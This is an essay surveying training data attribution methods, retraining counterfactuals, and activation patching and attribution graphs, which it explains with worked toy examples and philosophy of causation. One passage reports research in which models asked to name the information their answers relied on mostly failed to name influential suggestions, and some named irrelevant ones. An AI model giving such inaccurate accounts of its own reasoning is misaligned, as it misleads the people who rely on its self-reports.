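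A two-step training run is short enough to check by hand. Suppose the line y = θx starts at θ = 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1, first on (1, 1) and then on (2, 2). The first step moves θ to 0.1 and the second moves it to 0.46, so the line's height at x = 2 is 0.92. The first step also reduces the error on (2, 2), so the second step raises θ by 0.04 less than it otherwise would. The net effect of training on (1, 1) is therefore to raise θ by 0.06 and the height by 0.12. Retraining on (2, 2) alone gives a height of 0.80, which is lower by the same 0.12.

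The estimate is exact here because training uses each point only once. If training used (1, 1) again, its importance weight would enter the calculation twice, and f would no longer be linear in that weight. In general, MAGIC computes the slope correctly but still has to extrapolate from it.

Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting weights and data order fixed in their tests, so the runs differed only in their data. When they removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, MAGIC predicted the losses of a ResNet-9 with an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses almost exactly, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which averages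 over several models and so is better suited to predicting typical behavior than that of one particular run.

MAGIC works well only under certain conditions, one of which is that the deletions are small. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reran MAGIC on ResNet-9 and obtained an LDS of 0.91 for removing 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.78 for removing 5%. But for a GPT-2-style model that they fine-tuned on short stories, the scores stayed high, at 0.995 and 0.996.

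Training also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's importance weight should roughly double the change in f. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. But MAGIC then doesn't estimate the effect of the data used in those first steps, and a historical explanation may need to include that effect.

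The last condition is the amount of computation required. MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be run again for every behavior measure. One backward pass can compute the effects on any weighted sum of behaviors, so Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by choosing a limited number of sums and using them to estimate the effects on each behavior. One version, MAGE, is designed to recover the effects themselves, while another, SPELL, is designed to achieve a high LDS.

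For 500 test pictures, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.34 with 50 backward passes and 0.45 with 100, while MAGIC reached 0.91 with 500. At 100 passes, MAGE recovered the table of effects with a low relative error of 0.16, but its LDS was only 0.34. Relative error depends mostly on the few pictures that training examples affect strongly, while the LDS counts every picture equally. So there is still no substitute for MAGIC that accurately predicts hundreds of behaviors with much less computation.

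### The length of the training run

Other methods also follow the training run but use rougher approximations. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces these methods' errors to three sources: a formula that does not match the actual training procedure, approximations such as the straight-line extrapolation, and computer arithmetic, which turned out to matter little.

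The largest mismatch was in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the network's weights. Most existing formulas assume plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW uses running averages of past gradients and their squares to set the size of each weight's next step, so removing an example also changes the size of later steps.

Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this effect. They tested it by removing one example from one gradient step, replaying the rest of the run, and comparing the estimated and actual changes in loss. Their results are rank correlations across individual examples, so they can't be compared with an LDS.

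| Model | Learning rate | Plain-gradient formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | Lowest tested | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | Highest tested | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | Lowest tested | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | Highest tested | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Higher learning rates make the estimates less accurate because larger steps take the network's weights farther along a curved path that the formula treats as straight. The errors also accumulate from step to step. In small image classifiers, the estimates were almost perfect for examples used near the end of training and worse for earlier ones.

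MAGIC avoids the optimizer mismatch because it differentiates through the optimizer the developers used. But it too fails on long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but the test problems required adding and then multiplying.

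On the full training run of a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% would compound to a factor of about 10⁵³, more than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, each measured by retraining on just 12 subsets.

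The same method succeeded over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues saved a model with 152 million weights at four points, before, during and after it learned the skill, and applied MAGIC to the next 100 steps. The LDS was at least 0.86 in all four cases and at least 0.99 in three. Comparing gradients at a single point gave an LDS near zero on the same subsets. On the smaller model, however, MAGIC's LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, although the batch size also changed.

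Researchers can measure how data affects a skill at a chosen stage of its development. They cannot yet add these measurements together to get the effect over the whole training history, because each stage of training changes the model that the next stage starts from.

### Finding the documents behind an answer

For larger language models, researchers often replace the LDS with a simpler test of whether a method can find the documents from which the model learned a fact. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. TRAK found about 90% of these documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% in the same comparison. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the test questions reduced TRAK's success to almost zero.

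These failures do not necessarily mean that the methods misjudge retraining. When 50 documents duplicate each other's content, a low score for each could be correct. A simple keyword search also did well throughout, although it uses no information about the model. Finding the right documents is useful, but it is weak evidence that a method can estimate what retraining would produce.

Yu and colleagues also tested the methods by retraining. Using real facts, they removed the documents that each method ranked highest, trained the model again and measured how far its accuracy fell. With the usual loss gradients, removing the largest number of documents lowered accuracy by 8% for TRAK's choices and 30% for EK-FAC's. Computing gradients from the odds instead raised TRAK's figure to 40%. Doing the same for EK-FAC, and scoring each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens, raised its figure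 to 46%. These results are good evidence that the selected documents mattered as a group, but they don't show that the individual scores were accurate.

The choice of method can also change which documents appear important. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's representation of the text, or word overlap. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well in their rankings, but agreement between different kinds was low.

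Even two gradient-based methods, simple gradient similarity and curvature-corrected influence functions, had almost no rank correlation on average, yet the scores from one often predicted which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth fitted the prediction rule separately for each test output, so it could reverse the order when that worked better. The two methods therefore probably ranked documents similarly for some outputs and in nearly opposite orders for others. They cannot both estimate the same counterfactual well, but without retraining, the comparison cannot show which was right.

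### Small random deletions and large deliberate ones

The best estimates can now nearly replace retraining for predicting the effect of deleting a small random part of the data from fine-tuning or another short stretch of training. This requires that the starting weights and data order stay fixed and that there are only a few behaviors to explain. No estimates have done comparably well for a full pretraining run, even for a model with 86 million weights.

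Testing a claim about a structuring cause usually requires deleting a specific group of texts rather than a random sample, and often requires rewriting texts instead. To test whether medical texts made a model cautious, someone might remove or rewrite every cautious text about medicine. Deleting a random 1% of the data would remove only about 1% of those texts. A method could therefore correctly predict the effects of thousands of random deletions and still be wrong about the effect of removing all the cautious medical texts, especially if they are redundant, so that removing a few has little effect.

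Lee and colleagues tested a deliberate deletion of this kind by retraining. They took the 152-million-weight model at the point where it had begun to solve the test problems and continued training it without one type of arithmetic text. Without worked examples, it solved none of the 200 problems. When they instead removed the same amount of data at random, it solved 148. Without explanations in words, it solved about 144, nearly as many as with random removal.

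In MAGIC's scores over short stretches, worked examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces of text, and their average score was close to zero. Adding up the scores would have given little hint that the model could not learn the skill without them. Retraining is still the reliable way to find out how a large group of related examples affects a model, and at present that means using a model small enough to train many times.

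## Is a retraining counterfactual about this model or about models trained the same way?

Retraining produces a second model, which usually has different starting weights and sees its examples in a different order. Comparing the two models can therefore mislead someone who wants to know why the first behaves as it does. Dretske also explained what one animal does by what had happened to that animal. Suppose rats are trained to press a bar when a light comes on, and the light always comes on with a click. After identical training, half of the rats might press the bar whenever they hear a click in the dark, while the other half ignore it. The average response rate would be 50%, but each rat's own rate would be either 0% or 100%.

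### Error that no method can remove

Ilyas and Engstrom make this difference precise by splitting a method's prediction error in two. For a given training set, let f be the behavior measure of a newly trained model, which varies from run to run, and let m be its average over many runs. If a method predicts the value p, then

average of (p − f)² = (p − m)² + average of (f − m)²

The term (p − m)² is the reducible error, because a better method can bring p closer to m. The other term, the variance due to training randomness, is irreducible because it stays the same whatever the method predicts. Suppose half of the models trained on some dataset give a certain answer with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. The best prediction is 0.5, which has no reducible error but is wrong by 0.4 for every model.

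Datamodels and TRAK are methods for predicting m. For questions about one model, Ilyas and Engstrom propose single-model attribution, which fixes the starting weights, the data order and any other source of randomness. Each training set then produces exactly one model, so the irreducible error is zero.

Perfect single-model predictions would also give m, because one could average them over many choices of starting weights and data order. One cannot recover single-model predictions from m, since different individual effects can have the same average. Suppose that adding a document to the dataset above makes every model give the answer with probability 0.5. This lowers the probability by 0.4 in half of the models and raises it by 0.4 in the rest, so the document's average effect is zero. A document that changed nothing in any model would have the same average effect.

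In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for memorization, which is how training on a text affects the model's ability to predict it. They argue that averaging over training runs measures the memorization of an architecture rather than of a specific model, so they study one model and average over texts. They measure how much the model's log-probabilities for a batch of texts change from just before it trains on the batch to some later time, then subtract the change over the same period for texts it never trained on. If the average log-probability rises by 0.5 for the batch and by 0.3 for the unused texts, the average memorization is 0.2.

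This requires no retraining, only the assumption that the model's predictions of both sets of texts would have improved equally if it had trained on neither. But it measures only how training on a text affects the model's prediction of that same text, so it could not explain why a model gives cautious answers to medical questions that appear nowhere in its training data.

### Effects on the spread of outcomes

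*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) examined how far training randomness hides the effect of a single example. The researchers trained small image classifiers repeatedly with and without individual training images, and tested whether each image's effect on each test image differed from zero. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as evidence of an effect. With new starting weights each time, the average p-value was 0.331 for 150 handwritten digits and 0.692 for 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. When they kept the starting weights and varied only the data order, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Some pairs of training and test images showed stable effects, and the researchers recommended relying on attribution only for these.

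Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reply that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". In a small regression network, the correlation between predicted and actual effects approached 0.9 once they averaged over hundreds of runs. They also argue that the spread of outcomes is itself worth predicting.

One of their experiments fits curves to a small set of artificial points. Removing one point, x₃₀, moved the average prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other point did. Removing x₃₁ moved the average only modestly but made the predictions from different runs much more scattered. With handwritten digits, they also found training images whose removal made the runs more alike while barely changing the average.

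How removing data affects the average is a poor guide to how it affects the spread. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random tenths of the data in two tasks and ranked these groups by each effect. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their members in one task and 11% in the other, about what unrelated rankings would give.

A point like x₃₁ helps explain why a behavior was almost bound to develop, because without it the behavior would have depended much more on chance. But we can't infer from the change in spread what this particular model would have done without the point.

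### When the model saw the example

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) swapped two images from the same class in the training order and left the rest of the order unchanged. Existing attribution methods gave one of these images a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

Panda and colleagues treat this as a defect, because someone cleaning a dataset needs to know which examples will matter in the next training run. Their method, f-INE, scores an example by how easily one could tell from the behavior measure whether the model had trained on it, given the usual variation between runs. The score therefore reflects how reliable the example's effect is as well as its average size. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise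 does nothing. The average effects are equal, but someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first. Someone who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second.

When Panda and colleagues fine-tuned a language model three times, f-INE's scores varied 64% less between runs, relative to their average size, than those of a method based on average gradient similarity. This is an improvement for cleaning data, but when explaining one model, it could hide real differences between runs. If a training example really had more effect in a run where it came early, a score that is the same for every run leaves out part of each model's history.

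*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of removing an example from the particular step at which the model used it. An influence function cannot distinguish between steps, because it gives identical examples the same score wherever they occurred in training. In a language model with 410 million weights, Wang and colleagues found that examples had a large influence very briefly at the start of training, then little for a long time, and gradually more toward the end.

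Fixing the starting weights and data order creates its own problem, because a document's effect on a single model may then have nothing to do with its content. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, although this sensitivity fades quickly. Removing a document is also a disturbance, so an irrelevant document in an early batch might have a large single-model effect, but removing almost any other document from that batch would have disturbed the run just as much.

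One could check for this by copying the model just before it trains on the document, then continuing training several times with the document and several times without it, shuffling the later data differently each time. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar design, branch-and-hold, in which copies of a run differ in one factor for a limited period and then continue training.

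Large groups of documents seem to have more consistent effects. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs of models with 160 million and 410 million weights. The kinds of text that contributed the most and the least changed during training, and these changes were similar across runs, except in one run where training went badly wrong. Data order seemed to matter slightly more than starting weights, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for single images. An effect that appears in every run can still vary greatly in size. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), three reinforcement-learning runs with identical settings all produced the intended behavior, but its measured strengths were 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

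Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say what holding the data fixed would mean, since the model produces some of its own training data. Rege (2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. Both cancel what the model learned from one event, but replay keeps all the later data as they were, while recollection lets the altered model generate new data.

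Suppose the rat had learned nothing from its first food pellet. In a replay, it would still press the bar at the same times and receive the same later pellets, whereas in a recollection it might press less often and so receive fewer. Rege proves that replays do not, in general, determine the effect under recollection, and gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs. Recollection is better for explaining the rat's behavior by its history, because the first pellet may have mattered mainly by leading to the others.

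### Ten identical examples

A model's training history can also contain more causes than were needed to produce its behavior. For example, a model with one weight, θ, might predict y = θx, start with θ at 0, and train on ten copies of the point (1, 1) until the error is zero, which brings θ to 1. Any nine of the copies would also bring θ to 1, so if f = θ, each copy has an effect of zero. With none of them, θ would stay at 0, so the ten copies together have an effect of 1, although their individual effects add up to zero.

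The influence function also gives each copy zero. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient on each copy at the end of training is x(θx − y) = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the curvature is 10, so

estimated effect = −1 × (1/10) × 0 = 0

This is the correct leave-one-out effect, but the formula would also have given zero if there had been only one copy, because that copy's gradient would have been zero by the end of training. Without that copy, θ would have stayed at 0, so the estimate would have been wrong. The influence function therefore gives the same estimate for a redundant example as for one that was solely responsible for moving θ.

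Real datasets contain many exact and near copies. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) points out that when the rest of the data supports the same answer, removing a training example may barely change the model's prediction, even on an exact copy of that example. The paper rejects leave-one-out retraining as a gold standard partly for this reason.

The simplest remedy is to remove the whole group, which gives the correct effect of 1, but one has to find the group first. Ten examples form 1,023 possible groups, and here only removing all ten has any effect. Removing a thousand irrelevant documents along with those ten would have the same effect, so one also has to look for the smallest group that matters. The result still doesn't show which copies the model learned from.

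Another remedy is to average over subsets of the data. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the examples one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Only the first copy added changes θ. Each copy is the first in a tenth of the orders, so each scores 0.1, and the scores add up to 1, as they should.

Other averages give different scores. If a coin toss decides whether to include each copy, a copy makes a difference only when the other nine are all absent, which happens one time in 512. Each copy scores about 0.002, and the ten scores add up to about 0.02. Both this average and the Shapley value measure how useful a copy would be across hypothetical datasets. The Shapley value divides the credit equally because it treats identical examples alike, not because each copy contributed a tenth of the learning in the actual run.

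The remaining option is to follow the actual training path. Suppose training uses each copy once, with a learning rate of 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway from its current value to 1.

| Copy | θ after its step | Change in θ at its step | Effect on final θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Third | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| Tenth | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
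| All ten together | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The first copy moved θ halfway to 1, but leaving it out would lower the final value by only about 0.001, because the later copies would make up nearly all the difference. Each of the nine later steps halves the gap left by the omission, shrinking it from 0.5 to about 0.001. The tenth copy contributed only about 0.001, but no later step reduces its effect. Wang and colleagues describe the same process in language models, where a text about quantum computing loses influence if the model later trains on similar texts.

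Methods that follow the training path can therefore measure different things. MAGIC and the method of Wang and colleagues both estimate an example's effect on the final model, which is a matter of counterfactual dependence. TracIn adds up the changes in f at the steps that used an example, which is closer to actual causation. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with two stones thrown at a window. The first stone breaks the glass and the second flies through the empty frame, so the first caused the break even though the window would have broken without it.

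Adding up the changes step by step also has a weakness, because it counts only immediate changes in f. Suppose a model forms its vector for capital cities from some early documents, but the vector does not yet affect any answers. Those documents would score zero, even if the model could not have learned the capitals without them. Since a cause can fail either test, neither test defines causation.

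### Choosing a counterfactual for a structuring explanation

The claim that past data made C cause M in a particular model is about one training run. In the most suitable counterfactual, I think, we keep that run's starting weights and its history up to the relevant documents. We then change the whole group of documents that might have taught the behavior, such as all the cautious texts about medicine, and continue training several times, each with the later data in a different order. If most of these runs give the same result, it is unlikely to be an accident of one disturbance to training.

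Changing the whole group also avoids much of the trouble with redundancy, because we can give a structuring explanation without identifying which pellet taught the rat to press.

People outside the company that trained a model rarely have its starting weights and data order, so they may have to train new models. If nearly every new model is cautious when the medical texts are present and nearly none is when they are absent, the original model's caution probably depended on those texts too. If models trained on the same data vary widely, their average is weak evidence about any one model.

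Even when every model behaves alike, the internal causes may differ. If the light and the click always came together, all the rats would press at the same times, even if some were responding to the light and others to the click. A claim about a particular C therefore needs evidence from inside the model in question.

If removing the medical texts makes the model's caution about medicine disappear, that supports the structuring explanation, but if the caution remains, the explanation could still be true. The medical texts may have formed the link between C and M in the actual run, even if cautious legal texts would have made the model just as cautious about medicine without them. To find out, one would have to remove the two groups of texts both separately and together, and examine saved copies of the original model to see which texts it was training on when the link formed.

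## What does tracing activations explain that retraining does not, and the reverse?

Retraining shows how a model's behavior depends on its training data, but not which internal state, C, produces the behavior. Researchers look for C with activation-level attribution. They keep the trained weights fixed, change the input or an internal activation, and see whether the output changes. This requires no new training, and the results are about the original model rather than a second one with different starting weights.

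### Removing part of the input

The simplest experiment is to remove part of the input and run the model again. For pictures, a method called Occlusion covers some pixels with a grey square and measures how the prediction changes. For a language model, one can delete a sentence from the prompt.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's suggested answer had influenced a model by deleting the suggestion and asking the same question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the original answer matched it and at most one of the new answers did. If three or four of the new answers matched it, the model would probably have given that answer anyway.

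Asking the model was a poor substitute for this test. Zhou and colleagues instructed eleven leading models to name any information that their answers depended on. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two did so in 71% and 55% of cases, but they also named suggestions that had made no difference, in 65% and 23% of cases respectively.

Deleting part of a prompt has the same weakness as leaving out one training example. If a model would give the same answer without a suggestion in the prompt, deleting the suggestion will show no influence, even if the model used it to compute its original answer. Zhou and colleagues accept this, and describe what they measure as dependence rather than internal reliance. Detecting internal reliance requires intervening inside the model.

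### Replacing an internal value

Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal state by replacing it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the effect of a component as

effect of a component = f in the original run − f with the component's activations replaced

where f is again the behavior measure. The replacement values usually come from a run on a slightly different prompt. For example, one could look for the state that makes a model name a capital city as follows:

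1. Ask for the capital of Poland and record the probability of "Warsaw".
2. Ask for the currency of Poland instead, and save the activations from one layer.
3. Ask for the capital again, but insert the saved activations at that layer and let the later layers continue as normal.
4. Record the new probability of "Warsaw".

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the layer's activations have an effect of 0.7. Repeating the experiment with smaller parts of the layer narrows down where the state is.

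Path patching is more selective, because it replaces only what one component passes to one other component. Testing every connection this way takes a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of f with respect to that activation. Like an influence function, it assumes the slope is constant over the whole change.

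A circuit is a set of connections that produces a behavior. It is necessary if disabling it weakens the behavior, and sufficient if the behavior survives when everything outside the circuit receives activations from an altered prompt. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behavior. Networks often have several routes to the same output, so disabling one route may have little effect on the behavior.

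### Attribution graphs

Even when patching shows that a layer matters, the layer may do many unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, therefore break the calculation into smaller pieces called features, which people can often interpret. One feature might be active inside acronyms, for example, and another might make the model more likely to produce a word beginning with D. The method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing* draws an attribution graph of the features involved in one output:

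1. Train a second network, the transcoder, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons, which are the layers that process information at each token separately. The transcoder has up to 30 million features, but only a hundred or so are typically active at each token.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and save its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from the earlier ones. Keep these patterns fixed, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's imitation is inaccurate.
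3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. With the attention patterns fixed, each contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by a constant.
4. Remove the least important features and connections. This usually shrinks the number of nodes in the graph about tenfold and reduces the share of the behavior that the graph explains by about 20%.

In one example, the model was given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, starting from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path went through features that promote the word's first letter, and the paths met at features that promote "DAG".

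With the corrections included, the graph's output always matches the original model's on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this match is no evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism, since the corrections make up for whatever the transcoder misses. Without the corrections, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original model on only 50% of a set of test prompts.

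Ameisen and colleagues ran a better test, in which they switched off features in the original model and found that the actual effect of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its influence in the graph. They also compared how changes spread through the two networks. The effects were reasonably similar one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. An attribution graph is therefore better evidence for a single link between nearby layers than for a long chain from prompt to answer.

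*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related problem with other circuits built from interpretable features. The circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone reproduced the full behavior. These circuits also depended on correction terms that people could not understand, and removing those terms severely disrupted the model.

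Keeping the attention patterns fixed can also hide the most interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model had picked 1945. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

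The graphs also normally show only active features, so they can miss part of an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, part of the explanation may be that the "can't answer" features were inactive. To find these features, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin".

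### Three questions about one answer

Suppose that a model answers "Warsaw". Someone who asks why could want to know any of three things:

- **Why now?** The prompt asked for Poland's capital. Changing the prompt tests this explanation.
- **By what route?** Certain layers added a vector that turns a country into its capital. Patching tests this one.
- **Why does the model have that route?** It trained on certain texts about countries and capitals. Testing this requires changing the texts and training again.

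In Dretske's terms, the prompt is the triggering cause, the path traced through the activations is the process in which an internal state (C) causes the output (M), and the training texts are the structuring cause.

Activation-level methods can answer the first two questions but not the third, because different training histories can produce the same weights, and the weights and the input together determine every activation.

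### Two cues that always came together

A model with two weights shows how far the answers can diverge. It predicts

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are cues that are either present (1) or absent (0). Both weights start at 0. In every training example both cues are present and the correct output is 1. The two weights therefore receive identical gradients and rise together until they add up to 1, which leaves each at 1/2.

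On a test input with only the first cue, the output is 1/2, and all of it comes from that cue. Ablating the second cue (setting it to 0) does not change the output because the cue is already 0.

Now train the model again with the second cue absent from every example and the correct output still 1. The second weight receives no gradient and stays at 0, so the first has to rise all the way to 1. On the same test input, the output is now 1. The effect of the second cue's presence in training was therefore

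1/2 − 1 = −1/2

The output is so low because a cue is missing from the test input. During training, that cue contributed half of the prediction of the label, and the first weight stopped growing once the error reached zero. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals overshadowing. An animal trained on a light and a click together often responds less to the light alone than an animal trained on only the light.

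The other possible test inputs give different results:

| Cues in the test input | Output | Effect of the second cue in the input | Effect of the second cue in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When both cues are present, the disagreement is reversed. Deleting the second cue from the input halves the output, so the model uses that cue. But if the cue had never appeared in training, the output would still have been 1.

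Patching and retraining can give the same number even though they measure different things. If we give the second cue its training value of 1 during the first test, the output rises from 1/2 to 1, just as it did after retraining. A second model, trained on examples with one cue at a time and a correct output of 1/2 for each, also ends up with both weights at 1/2, so the patch has the same result. But removing the second cue from this model's training data would leave its response to the first cue at 1/2, so the second cue's effect in training was 0, compared with −1/2 for the first model.

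The two models have identical weights, so no experiment on their activations could distinguish their histories. Lockery and Stich's garage door example raises the same difficulty, because the circuit looks the same whatever the friend's reason for connecting it.

Retraining, conversely, cannot always show how a network computes its output. One network might add the two cues together in a single internal unit, while another passes them to the output through separate units. Both could respond identically to every change in the training data. Disabling one of these units would distinguish them, because the first network would lose its whole output and the second only half.

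These differences are easy to miss because the methods share so much mathematics. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that attribute an output to parts of the input, to training data and to internal components. All three kinds use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. LIME, for instance, fits the same kind of formula as a datamodel, but to parts of an input instead of training examples. Researchers have also used Shapley values to divide credit among input features, training examples or neurons.

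Zhang and colleagues describe data attribution as a study of training and the other two methods as studies of the finished model. They still conclude that the methods differ mainly in perspective, and that improvements to one kind could help the others. This is convincing as a claim about techniques, and redundancy does cause trouble for all three. But the same technique can measure different things. In the two-cue model, removing the second cue from the input gives 0, while removing it from the training data gives −1/2. Both numbers are correct, so it would be a mistake to treat one as a quicker estimate of the other, or to add them as shares of the credit for an output.

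### If the weights determine the output, what does the data explain?

There is a simple argument that training history explains nothing about what a model does. Once we know the weights and the input, learning about the training data does not improve our prediction of the output:

P(output | input, weights, data) = P(output | input, weights)

Philosophers say that the weights screen off the training data from the output. A new program with the two-cue model's weights copied in by hand would give the same outputs without any training, so the training history seems to add nothing to an explanation of those outputs.

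The equation is correct, but a similar one holds for the prompt. Given the activations in a model's last layer and the weights that turn them into an output, the prompt adds nothing to the prediction, yet nobody concludes that it fails to explain the output. An intermediate cause screens off an earlier one whenever the earlier one acts only through it, so the equation shows that training data affects an output through the weights.

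The argument also depends on treating the output as the thing to be explained. A structuring explanation is about why C causes M, and that connection is in the weights. If we hold the weights fixed, we assume the fact we are trying to explain. In the two-cue model, once we know that the first weight is 1/2, the data doesn't help us predict the output, but we still need it to explain why that weight is 1/2 and not 1.

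The philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, a standard account of causation, supports both halves of this reply. It holds that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies this account to language models. With the weights fixed, no change to the training data can alter the output, so the data is not a direct cause of the output. But the data is a cause of the weights, and the weights are a cause of the output. Likewise, the electrician affects the heater only through the wiring.

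The screening-off argument does establish that training history affects an output only through the weights. Someone who only wants to predict or block a finished model's next answer therefore does not need the history if they understand the weights well enough.

### Views on which question matters

Many interpretability researchers think an explanation should describe the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that the reason for a model's prediction lies in its internal mechanisms. They judge an explanation by whether its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so an account that only gets the outputs right could still be wrong. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, say that a mechanistic explanation in the strictest technical sense is a causal account of how internal representations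 turn an input into an output. They also point out that human explanations usually pick out the causes closest to the outcome. Such explanations would usually leave out a document from early in training, because it is far from the outcome.

Mechanists have good reason to distrust vague appeals to training. Millière and Buckner warn against the "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of thinking that we can settle what a model is capable of by saying that it only predicts the next token. A model trained to do that could solve a problem by memorizing answers or by learning a general method, and we can't tell which from the objective alone. Saying that a model learned something "from the internet" is just as vague. A retraining counterfactual about a particular group of texts avoids this objection because it specifies what would have to change for the behavior to be different.

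Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers pay too little attention to training. They contrast asking why a model did something on a given input with asking "why did the model develop this behavior?" They accept that the first question is useful to companies that need to check their products, but think it is limited as science.

One example concerns neurons that respond to only one class of image. These neurons seemed likely to help explain how image classifiers work, until researchers found that they harmed performance. Experiments on the finished network could show this harm, but not why a network trained to perform well had such neurons. Later work on training showed that they were left over from an early stage of learning.

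Biderman and colleagues also note that sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, find plausible-looking features even in networks with random weights. An interpretable feature may therefore not be something the network learned.

However, they want theories that apply to any model a training process could produce, whereas a structuring explanation in Dretske's sense is about the history of one animal or one model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) have a similar ambition in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They compare the study of mechanisms to biology and a future theory of training to physics, and expect the two to support each other.

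Explaining the two-cue model takes both general theory and the model's particular history. A general fact about gradient steps explains why two weights that start at zero end up equal when their cues always occur together. But no theory of learning implies that the cues always occurred together in this model's training data.

On a less partisan view, the right explanation depends on what one wants to do with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defends explanatory pluralism, the view that researchers may need several models of one system for different purposes. The paper has different levels of mechanism in view, such as an organ and its cells, but the point extends naturally to past and present causes. An engineer who wants to stop a deployed model from giving a dangerous answer needs to know how its activations produce that answer, but to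 keep the next model from learning it, the engineer needs to know which training data would teach it.

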